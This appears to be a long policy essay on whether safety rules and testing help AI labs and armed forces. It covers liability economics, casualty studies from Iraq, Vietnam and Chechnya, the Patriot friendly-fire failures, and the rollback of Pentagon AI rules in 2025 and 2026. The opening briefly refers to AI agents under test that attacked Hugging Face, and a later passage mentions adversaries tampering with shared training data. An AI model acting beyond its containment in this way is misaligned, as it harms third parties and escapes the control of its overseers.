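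The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and Hugging Face had not bought their services. OpenAI's own customers could have remained happy with the service they received, so OpenAI would have lost little or no money in an ordinary market. A lawsuit is one way to make it pay for the harm. If California wins substantial damages, every lab will have a financial reason to contain its agents better. If California loses, or settles for an amount that OpenAI barely notices, labs may reasonably conclude that they can afford such incidents.

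### Losses that nobody's price includes

Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe. Suppose a lab's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, spread evenly over 300 million people. The expected damage is $100 million a year, or about 33 cents per person. A selfish customer would pay at most 33 cents a year to remove the danger, and switching to another lab wouldn't remove it, because the first lab would still have all its other customers. Generous customers would pay more, but they would still know that cancelling one subscription makes hardly any difference.

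The lab has the same problem on a larger scale. If it is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, however much damage it does. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, a hundredth of the total. If it could remove the danger by spending $10 million a year, society would gain a net $90 million a year, but the lab would lose a net $9 million. Making the catastrophe ten times as large wouldn't change the lab's calculation, because its loss would still be capped at $1 billion.

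A more valuable lab has more to lose, so this problem shrinks as labs grow in value. It doesn't disappear, because an engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company is worth.

Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, describe the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that then required nuclear plants to carry about $660 million of insurance. Compulsory insurance can make owners pay for part of a risk in advance, if insurers charge dangerous plants more. But the economist Anthony Heyes points out that the same law largely freed individual operators from liability for damage beyond their own sites. Reactor owners therefore had little financial reason to prevent such damage, apart from the fear of losing their own plant or being shut down.

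Hausman calls this a market failure. The threat of closure by a regulator could still make reactor owners careful, even if customers knew nothing about reactor safety. An AI lab would have a similar incentive if an authority could take an unsafe model off the market, because the lab would lose sales every week the model was unavailable. The threat would have less effect on a lab that was about to run out of money, because it would have few future profits to protect and a risky release might be its only chance of making any.

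## Whether restraint and testing have helped armed forces

Armed forces have no customers to lose after an accident, and no regulator can shut them down until they improve, so caution is in their own interest mainly if it helps them win. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan in 2009, made this argument when he told his troops to hold back if their fire might kill civilians. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) quotes him as saying that "the only thing that matters here is winning", and that NATO could win only by convincing Afghans that it would protect them.

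Commanders can make a similar case for testing, since a weapon that hits the wrong target doesn't help them win either. The claim that sparing civilians helps armed forces is easier to check, because detailed records from several wars show where civilians died and what happened there next.

### Civilian deaths and later attacks

An army fighting insurgents needs civilians to tell it who the insurgents are and where they have buried bombs. Someone whose cousin died at an army checkpoint may keep quiet. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, looked for this effect in weekly records from Iraq's 104 districts between 2004 and 2009.

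The study compared weeks with similar recent histories of violence. Comparing violent districts with quiet ones wouldn't have shown whether civilian deaths lead to insurgent attacks, because heavy fighting produces both. When fighting is equally intense, whether a stray bullet kills a civilian is largely luck, so the deaths themselves probably explain any later difference in attacks.

For each civilian killed by the US-led Coalition, insurgents carried out about 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week. Half the incidents killed two people or fewer, and in a district of average size two deaths meant about 0.9 extra attacks. The increase lasted between two and five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, they seemed to carry out fewer attacks the following week, though the evidence for this is weaker.

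The kinds of attack that increased support the explanation about information. Shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours can often warn soldiers about, became more common, but rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, did not. More direct evidence comes from *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016), which found that Iraqis gave the Coalition fewer tips after it killed civilians. Felter and Shapiro estimated that a typical incident reduced the number of tips by about 1.6 in the following week.

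How much this mattered militarily is less certain. When Condra and Shapiro used week-to-week changes in every district instead of matched weeks, the effect was in the same direction but about 60 times smaller, and it came from the more urban districts. An earlier paper they wrote with others, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), found that civilian deaths increased later violence in Afghanistan but found no similar reaction in Iraq.

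Evidence from Vietnam supports the same conclusion. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, used American advisers' ratings of who controlled each of more than 10,000 hamlets. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong insurgents fully controlled in July 1969, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51 percent of the others.

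The Americans may have bombed the places where the Viet Cong were strongest and would have kept control anyway. Kocher and his colleagues found the same result after adjusting for earlier control of each hamlet and its surroundings, but they could not adjust for what ground troops were doing. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) uses a better comparison. A computer gave each hamlet a security score and rounded it, and the rounded score influenced where aircraft bombed, so two hamlets with almost identical scores before rounding could get very different amounts of bombing. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

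### The opposite result in Chechnya

In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen villages during the war that began in 1999. The strikes came from two bases and killed at least 265 people. Much of the shelling followed a doctrine of firing at random times to make movement dangerous, and some was done by drunken soldiers. Neither kind of shelling singled out villages where the rebels were gaining or losing strength, so the strikes were close to an experiment.

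Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled. In the shelled villages, insurgent attacks fell from an average of 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after it. In the other villages, they fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The difference between these changes amounts to a 24 percent reduction in attacks, and Lyall found no sign that the insurgents had moved to neighboring villages instead. He estimates that the shelling saved the lives of about 71 soldiers on the Russian side.

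Kocher and his colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Lyall's. They measured who controlled a village, whereas Lyall counted attacks, and insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack anyone there. The rebels in Chechnya also belonged to small local groups, so frightened villagers could press them to stop. Villagers in Vietnam had much less influence over the Viet Cong, a national organisation with outside support.

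The amount of violence may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study of Chechnya by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov. By his estimates, an average locality would see fewer than one rebel attack in the month after no government violence, 18 after 100 government operations, and fewer than one again after 250. Government violence may create enemies until it becomes extreme enough to crush them. This fits Lyall's result only loosely, because the strikes Lyall studied killed fewer than two people each on average.

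Lyall calls such shelling morally abhorrent and a war crime, and warns against drawing conclusions about who wins wars from what happens in 90 days. Russia never tried to win the villagers over, so Lyall could not test whether restraint would have reduced attacks even more. But he points out that human-rights campaigners' best argument for persuading armies, that indiscriminate violence is ineffective, will be false in at least some wars. A Russian commander who opposed shelling villages only for that reason could have used his own casualty figures to justify continuing.

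### The price of holding fire

In July 2009, McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses and acknowledged that holding back would put his own troops at risk. His officers called this "courageous restraint". NATO forces killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the order and about 0.02 afterwards. The fall began in late May, when commanders started to stress the need to avoid civilian casualties. These figures are good evidence that troops obeyed, but not that obeying helped to win the war.

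Soldiers saw the drawbacks immediately. Felter and Shapiro describe a platoon of US Army Rangers who came under fire from a thick-walled building and had a man seriously wounded. They asked for a helicopter to fire a missile at the building, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. The restrictions protected the Taliban as well as civilians. Because the Taliban caused most civilian deaths, Felter and Shapiro think this protection probably contributed to the overall rise in such deaths that year.

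Shapiro told an audience in Washington that he estimated avoiding ten typical incidents of civilian harm in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, would mean six fewer attacks on US personnel and one fewer American casualty, RFE/RL reported. By that estimate, a commander who counted only American casualties could accept at most one extra casualty from holding fire to avoid those ten incidents. To justify two, he would have to value Afghan lives for their own sake or expect some larger benefit to the campaign.

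McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, kept the emphasis on avoiding civilian deaths but revised the order in 2010. He made protecting troops and protecting civilians equal moral imperatives, and he forbade junior commanders to add restrictions of their own. (The Pentagon's later programme for reducing civilian harm also relied partly on the strategic case for restraint.)

All these studies concern insurgencies, in which armies depend on what civilians tell them. In a conventional war between states, a tank division can find the enemy's tanks without civilians' help, and Felter and Shapiro write that civilian casualties do little to stop an army from concentrating its firepower and taking ground.

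When an army no longer needs civilians' help, there can even be a humanitarian argument for using more force. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) describes this change in the campaign against Islamic State, which held large cities. The American commander, General Stephen Townsend, said in 2017 that the best way to end the suffering was to "win in Mosul and win in Raqqa and do it fast". His forces still used precision weapons and took measures to avoid civilian deaths. But if speed saves lives, a commander can defend almost any bombardment as humane, provided he expects it to shorten the battle.

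Restraint might still help in a war between large states by keeping allies on side, but none of these studies measured that.

### Trusting a machine too much

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges and found that they supported adopting AI-enabled weapons they did not fully trust. This "trust paradox", which he described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023, complicates Jake Sullivan's argument that trust speeds adoption, which assumes that people are slow to use systems they doubt. Human oversight and precision made the officers more trusting, which suggests that safeguards can build confidence. But an armed force whose officers will accept a system without trusting it has less need of those safeguards to get it adopted.

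People can also trust a system too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

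The participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Still, a short introductory course might leave soldiers at the level of knowledge where they trust AI too much.

Suppose an operator working alone identifies 85 percent of aircraft correctly, and an AI system identifies 95 percent in good conditions but only 70 percent under jamming. The operator should follow the system in good conditions and ignore it under jamming. Testing helps if she learns from it when the system is less accurate than she is. If testing produces only a certificate of 95 percent accuracy, she will follow the system under jamming too and identify fewer aircraft correctly than she would have alone.

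Testing can also lead people to use a system more carelessly. In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an account by Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved its widespread use after a check of several hundred names found that it was right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. If the officers are right, testing increased trust and so sped up adoption, much as Sullivan said it would, but it did not protect the people who were wrongly marked.

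### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire automatically, shows how poor reliability can harm an army. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed all or nearly all of them. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, so about one engagement in six was against their own side.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked a working connection to the wider network, which could have corrected the mistake, and its crew had about a minute to decide. The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery's radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to his aircraft.

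Commanders then kept Patriot launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. A battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

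These failures killed three allied airmen and also reduced the army's fighting power. It lost two aircraft and a radar, and its pilots had to treat their own air defences as a threat. Keeping launchers on standby gave up some of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly. Training exercises had revealed the same weakness before the war, but nobody had fixed it. NASA had likewise known about the problem with its O-rings. The Patriot's problem therefore came more from ignoring test results than from a lack of testing.

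The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in a theatre with about 60 Patriot units, so there were possibly millions of chances for a battery to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, an error rate that looks negligible in a trial can lead to deaths.

### Lower standards or later weapons

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argue that the United States will weaken its own forces if it lowers safety standards to win an AI race with China. They explain that to judge whether a dangerous machine is safe enough, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate in a particular use. Engineers then have to show, with evidence about that use, that the machine stays within the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that American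 researchers developed this method for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they don't accept that a race is a reason to abandon it.

Such limits can be demanding. On one common scale, a safety system at the lowest level is allowed to fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it has to act, and a system at the highest level between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even at the highest level, a system would fail 10 to 100 times in a million. Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent is at the very bottom of the scale.

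According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have replaced this method with tests of general ability and loosened the meaning of terms such as "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation authorities certify a design against requirements for how it will fly, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Likewise, a language model's success at puzzles can't show that it will identify targets correctly.

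They expect lower standards to hurt American forces because unreliable systems will cause mistakes in battle and commercial models will give enemies new ways to attack. For example, an enemy could tamper with the training data or software that military and civilian versions share. They cite engineering practice and published security research, and quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. This is strong evidence that the weaknesses exist, but it doesn't show how often an enemy will exploit them or whether a force that waits for better systems will do better in battle.

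Khlaaf and Myers West also refuse to use human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to treat equal error rates as equal danger, since a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, unlike a thousand tired soldiers. But a commander still has to compare a new system with whatever her troops will use without it, which may be worse.

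The opposing argument, which the Department of War made to its leaders in January 2026, is that fielding systems slowly is the greater danger. The Patriot's history offers some evidence for this. In February 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error had built up in the software of a Patriot battery that had been running for more than 100 hours. The army had already released a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Faster delivery would have saved the soldiers, but a test in which the system ran for several days without a restart might also have saved them.

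In another often-cited case, from 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested armoured trucks that could withstand buried bombs. The trucks were not a Pentagon priority until Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, made them one in 2007. Franz Gayl, a civilian adviser to the Marine Corps, argued that the delay had led to hundreds of deaths. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that the trucks had saved few more lives than cheaper vehicles with medium armour. Even if Gayl is right, money and bureaucracy caused most of the delay, so the case provides little evidence about the downsides of testing.

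How long testing takes depends heavily on the reliability required. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, which takes 300 days at 100 trials a day. For a failure rate below 1 in 100, they need about 300 trials, or three days.

Whether more testing is worth the delay depends on how long the army will use the system. Suppose a drone-defence system saves ten soldiers a month but kills three by mistake, and another three months of testing would reduce the three to one. The delay would lose a net 21 lives, and the tested system would then save two more lives a month than the untested one, so it would take about eleven months of use to make up the loss. An army would therefore field the system now if it expected a short war, but test it first if it expected to use it for ten years.

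An army can also field a system early and improve it as failures appear, which would make waiting less valuable. That works only if someone acts on the failures, and nobody did when exercises exposed failures in the Patriot missile system.

### Recent operations

The most useful public figures on AI in recent fighting come from Ukraine. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch doesn't need it.

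This is good evidence that reliability wins battles, although it is an estimate and not the result of a controlled trial. It gives less support to long testing before use, because Ukrainian developers improved their drones by sending them to the front and revising them quickly. Learning this way is acceptable when a failure usually means losing only a small drone, but not when an air-defence system might shoot down an airliner.

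Much less is public about American operations. News outlets reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, but did not say what the model had contributed. To judge whether testing had helped, researchers would need to know how often such systems were wrong, how often people noticed the errors, and how comparable units did without the systems. Armed forces have published almost none of this for operations in 2025 and 2026. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military classification hides how forces use these models and corporate secrecy hides how companies built them.

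## The Pentagon's rules for AI, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon reveals little about how its AI performs in operations, but it has published rules for autonomous weapons and AI since 2012, usually with its reasons. At first, the reasons were mostly to prevent accidents and obey the law. Later, officials added that the rules would help the armed forces move faster, and in 2026 a new secretary gave speed as the reason for removing many rules.

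### A directive about accidents

In November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The Federation of American Scientists reported that month that the guidelines aimed to minimise failures that "could lead to unintended engagements". The directive lists possible causes of these failures, including human error, faulty code and enemy cyberattacks. Paul Scharre, who later wrote about friendly-fire deaths caused by the Patriot missile system, led the group that drafted the directive.

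The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, it may be enough that an officer decides when to switch it on. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, although people sometimes describe it in those ways.

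Legal and military reasons both supported this policy. A weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill civilians, which can break the law of war, or it may kill allied pilots, as the Patriot did. The Pentagon therefore did not need to decide which reason mattered more.

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect in January 2023. It requires two approvals for autonomous weapons that need senior review, one before formal development and another before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators must have adequate training and controls they can readily understand, and that testing must cover software and hardware.

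These requirements may have made autonomous weapons easier to build. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported that the revision turned a vague review into a clear procedure without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the site he thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light". This supports Jake Sullivan's argument that uncertainty makes people cautious, since a manager who knows which approvals a weapon needs can start work on it.

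It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether the review ever stopped a weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process or to say whether they had approved any.

### How speed became a reason for ethics

The Pentagon's principles for AI began with *AI Principles*, a 2019 proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers. The board spent 15 months on the proposal and consulted more than 100 experts. Its reasons were mostly moral or legal. The board derived the principles from the US Constitution, the law of war and democratic values, and wanted a serious discussion of norms "long before there has been an incident".

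The board also wrote about strategic advantage. It held that the Pentagon had a duty to stay ahead of adversaries who would use AI in ways inconsistent with its values. It treated ethics as a reason to seek an advantage and did not claim, as later arguments did, that ethics would produce one. The board assured readers that the principles were not designed to "restrict the Department's capabilities", but did not say what should happen if they did.

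It recommended that the Pentagon sort uses of AI by risk, adopting mature technology quickly where little could go wrong and taking more care elsewhere. It also wanted the principles to last, but proposed to secure them through official department channels, which a later secretary could use to change them.

Mark Esper, President Trump's secretary of defense, adopted the principles in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* names five:

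- **Responsible:** personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel understand how systems work and can audit them.
- **Reliable:** systems have well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout a system's life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

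The Pentagon made the final wording firmer than the board's in one respect, replacing "should" with "will", but weaker in others. The board had wanted people to be responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development and use, but the Pentagon omitted "outcomes". An officer who follows every procedure is clearly responsible for using a system, but less clearly for what it then does. The Pentagon also dropped the board's specific mention of escalation, the danger that a system's unintended behaviour might widen a conflict.

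Esper said that the United States had to speed up its adoption of AI to "prevail on future battlefields", and that nothing would change its "steadfast commitment to responsible and lawful behavior". He didn't say that this commitment would speed up adoption.

Two years later, that claim was prominent in the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), a plan for putting the principles into practice. Its foreword still appeals to the armed forces' commitment to lawful and ethical behaviour, but also says that the framework removes "uncertainty and hesitancy" and "enables us to move faster". The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the principles and this plan.

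Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, attributed America's lead over China to a free society "committed to responsible-use values and ideals" (Nextgov, *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI*, 2024). By October 2024, the Pentagon's position was that the choice between responsible and rapid AI was "a false one". In a speech on the 29th of that month, Hicks said that the department had to be both because "we don't have the luxury of choosing", and that its policies had made its AI "more resilient and effective than ever" (Olay, *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use*, 2024).

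Hicks gave no measurements to show that the rules had sped things up. Such measurements would have been hard to produce, because the Pentagon would have needed to compare similar projects with and without the rules. She also wanted to move quickly, and in August 2023 had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Because she insisted on both speed and safety, she never said publicly which she would give up if she had to.

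### Fewer testers and less work on civilian harm

The first large changes came in 2025, before the new leadership had published an AI strategy. In May, Pete Hegseth, Trump's new secretary of defense, cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to at most 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). The office oversees tests in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions, and it is independent of the people who develop and buy the weapon.

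He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, which made it harder for the Pentagon to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The word "non-statutory" mattered because Congress had created the office by law in 1983, after concluding that the armed services were too lenient in judging their own weapons. Under that law, the Senate must confirm the office's director, who reports directly to the secretary. The law also requires that the director have enough professional staff to do the job but sets no number, so Hegseth could decide that 46 people were enough even though he could not abolish the office.

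Civilian protection also weakened. In 2022, after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, Hegseth's predecessor, Lloyd Austin, set up a programme to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. He defended it as a moral duty and a strategic priority. Later that year, Congress required the secretary to operate one part of it, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how to reduce such harm.

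In March 2025, news outlets reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the office that ran the programme, along with the center. Hegseth generally justified such changes on grounds of lethality. In a speech to senior officers that September, he promised "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He did not dispute the evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan that civilian deaths can lead to more attacks on troops, but it played no visible part in the decision.

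Weapons testing did have problems. A Military.com report, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and asking users for feedback throughout. Testers who join early can find faults while they are still easy to fix, so the Pentagon might have avoided some of the delay that Hegseth complained about without reducing testing. But testers would have needed time to join projects early, and Hegseth had just cut the staff of the office that oversees them.

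### The memo of January 2026

In a memo to senior leaders on 9 January 2026, Hegseth turned this preference for speed into an AI strategy for the Department of War. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

The ranking applies to all military AI, and the memo's seven leading projects range from software agents for office work to AI that helps plan attacks. The Defense Innovation Board had wanted speed where little could go wrong and caution where a lot could. Whether testing is worth the delay depends on the system, but Hegseth assumes, before anyone has looked at the system, that the delay always does more harm than the testing would prevent.

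He also told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. If testers ran 100 trials a day for 30 days and saw no failures, they could be 95 percent confident only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. That may be enough for a program that drafts letters but far too little for one that helps choose targets. Testers have to gather most of this evidence again for each new model.

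The 30-day goal would also be hard to meet under Directive 3000.09 for some autonomous weapons. If a new model changed a weapon's algorithms enough to take it outside its earlier approval, the weapon would need two more senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding.

Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring policies. On a charitable reading, he objected only to testing policies that slow experiments for no good reason, since he also wanted constant field trials and user feedback within days. But he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which makes it easy to call almost any delay unreasonable.

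To remove the blockers, he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. It can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute and pass other obstacles up the hierarchy. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also receives monthly reports on how fast the leading projects are moving. NASA's booster manager was in a similar position when he waived the launch constraint before the Challenger accident.

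Hegseth also wanted future funding to depend mainly on how much people used an AI system and what it did for their missions, and he ordered a review of the resources for exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. None of the measures he asked for specifically counts errors, accidents or civilian deaths, although an official could include them under "mission impact".

The memo also changed the meaning of responsible AI. Under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He required contracts for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term within 180 days, by 8 July. This demand had already led to a dispute with Anthropic. In 2020, responsible AI had meant that the Pentagon accepted duties of judgment, testing and control, but most of the requirements in this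 part of the memo apply to suppliers.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy omits any mention of ethical use but does not explicitly rescind the existing policy on human control of weapons. The article warns that commanders might interpret that policy differently or ignore it. It also finds that the new strategy has much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which also emphasised adopting commercial AI quickly. Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, so officials could rewrite the older rules without announcing their repeal.

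### What became of the older rules

The 2020 principles seem to have remained in place, at least formally. In October 2026, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a GAO audit in which officials said that weapons and other projects that use AI did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The auditors could hardly have checked this if the Pentagon had withdrawn the guidelines.

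*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, cites a GAO audit from that month. It reports that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed and that nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished. If those figures are right, the new leadership may not deserve all the blame, because the plan was already two and a half years old when Hegseth took over.

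Directive 3000.09 has a less certain future. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they could also give each year's leadership a chance to loosen them. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it.

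The memorandum also replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI, the policy that Sullivan had presented in his October 2024 speech. The guidance accompanying Biden's memorandum had banned some uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

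That criticism would be too harsh on testing, where the president gave agencies specific instructions. He ordered them to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", to develop standard testing methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for national security uses. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is close to what the Pentagon had called "governable" in 2020. However, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so carrying out these instructions depends on officials who are also under orders to hurry.

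Some opponents of a quick rewrite of the rules also appealed to military advantage. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked whether adversaries might exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting US forces. He also asked how the department would stop an enemy from manipulating such weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians. These questions probably got the attention of people who cared most about winning, though those people could still reply that the armed forces would lose more by waiting.

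### New priorities or new leaders

One explanation for the reversal is that officials had argued for responsible AI as a way to go faster, so it lost its main justification once their successors decided that it slowed the Pentagon down. Another is that Hegseth had different values and would have overturned the rules whatever the argument for them.

The timing supports the second explanation. The cuts to the testing office came only seven months after the claim that the choice was false. DeepSeek's release of a strong Chinese model in January 2025 may have made the race feel more urgent, but the leadership changed much more abruptly than the technology did. Hegseth had also attacked restrictive rules of engagement and military lawyers in a 2024 book, before he had any responsibility for AI.

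Civilian protection provides the clearest evidence for it. The Pentagon tried to close a centre that studies civilian harm, which would hardly speed up the purchase of AI, so a sudden need for speed can't explain the attempt. Hegseth's public argument was about freeing troops from restraint, not about a conventional war with China, in which a leader might have thought that local civilians' goodwill would matter less.

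Different values don't explain everything, though. Trump was president both when the Pentagon adopted the principles and when it stopped talking about them, so a change of party can't fully account for the shift. His 2026 memorandum mostly kept the parts of responsible AI that help a system's owner, such as reliability and control, while other parts, such as the concern with bias and suppliers' limits on use, disappeared or came under attack. Someone who cared only about military advantage would have made much the same choices.

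Hegseth also kept his predecessors' goal of moving fast enough to stay ahead of China. He therefore didn't have to argue that ethics was unimportant, only that delay was worse, and he needed no more evidence for this than Hicks had offered for the opposite. Hicks's argument made his easier to make, even if he would have reached the same position without it.

The Pentagon probably turned against these safeguards so quickly because its new leaders had different values. The older appeal to speed helps explain how it could do so without openly rejecting responsible AI. We can't tell what the previous leaders would have done under the same pressure. They kept their weapons reviews secret and publicly denied that speed and responsibility conflicted, so we know of no case in which they gave up a valuable weapon to keep a rule. In terms of the earlier example, their *w*, the value they placed on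 safety for its own sake, could have been large or close to zero.

Moral reasons did not protect the rules either. The 2020 principles were explicitly based on law and ethics, and Esper had said that nothing would change the commitment behind them. Six years later, a successor issued an AI strategy that did not mention them.

### Rules the board cannot waive

What the Pentagon could do with a safeguard depended more on whether it was in a statute than on the reasons people had given for it.

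| Safeguard | Who can change it | What happened in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing office | Congress | Hegseth cut the staff by about half |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Congress | The Pentagon reportedly moved to close it |
| AI principles of 2020 | The secretary | Hegseth left them out of his AI strategy |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders | Trump ordered an update |
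| Biden's memorandum on AI | The president | Trump rescinded it |

The Barrier Removal Board can waive Pentagon policies but not acts of Congress, and it can't release the United States from the Geneva Conventions. Removing a safeguard is therefore slower and more public when it is set by statute, because the department has to persuade Congress to repeal it. But the law did not stop Hegseth from halving the testing office, and a centre established by law can still have too few people to do anything useful.

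Many AI systems also fall outside the testing laws. Federal law forbids the Pentagon to move a major weapons programme into full production before completing operational tests. This rule covers a fighter jet but not a chatbot subscription, even if officers use the chatbot to plan an attack. Department policy covers much of what the law leaves out, but the board can waive that policy.

Congress has regulated autonomous weapons mainly by asking for information. A law from December 2023 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, but the change doesn't need their approval. Congress went a little further on nuclear weapons in December 2024, declaring it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. That declaration remained when Trump rescinded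 Biden's memorandum.

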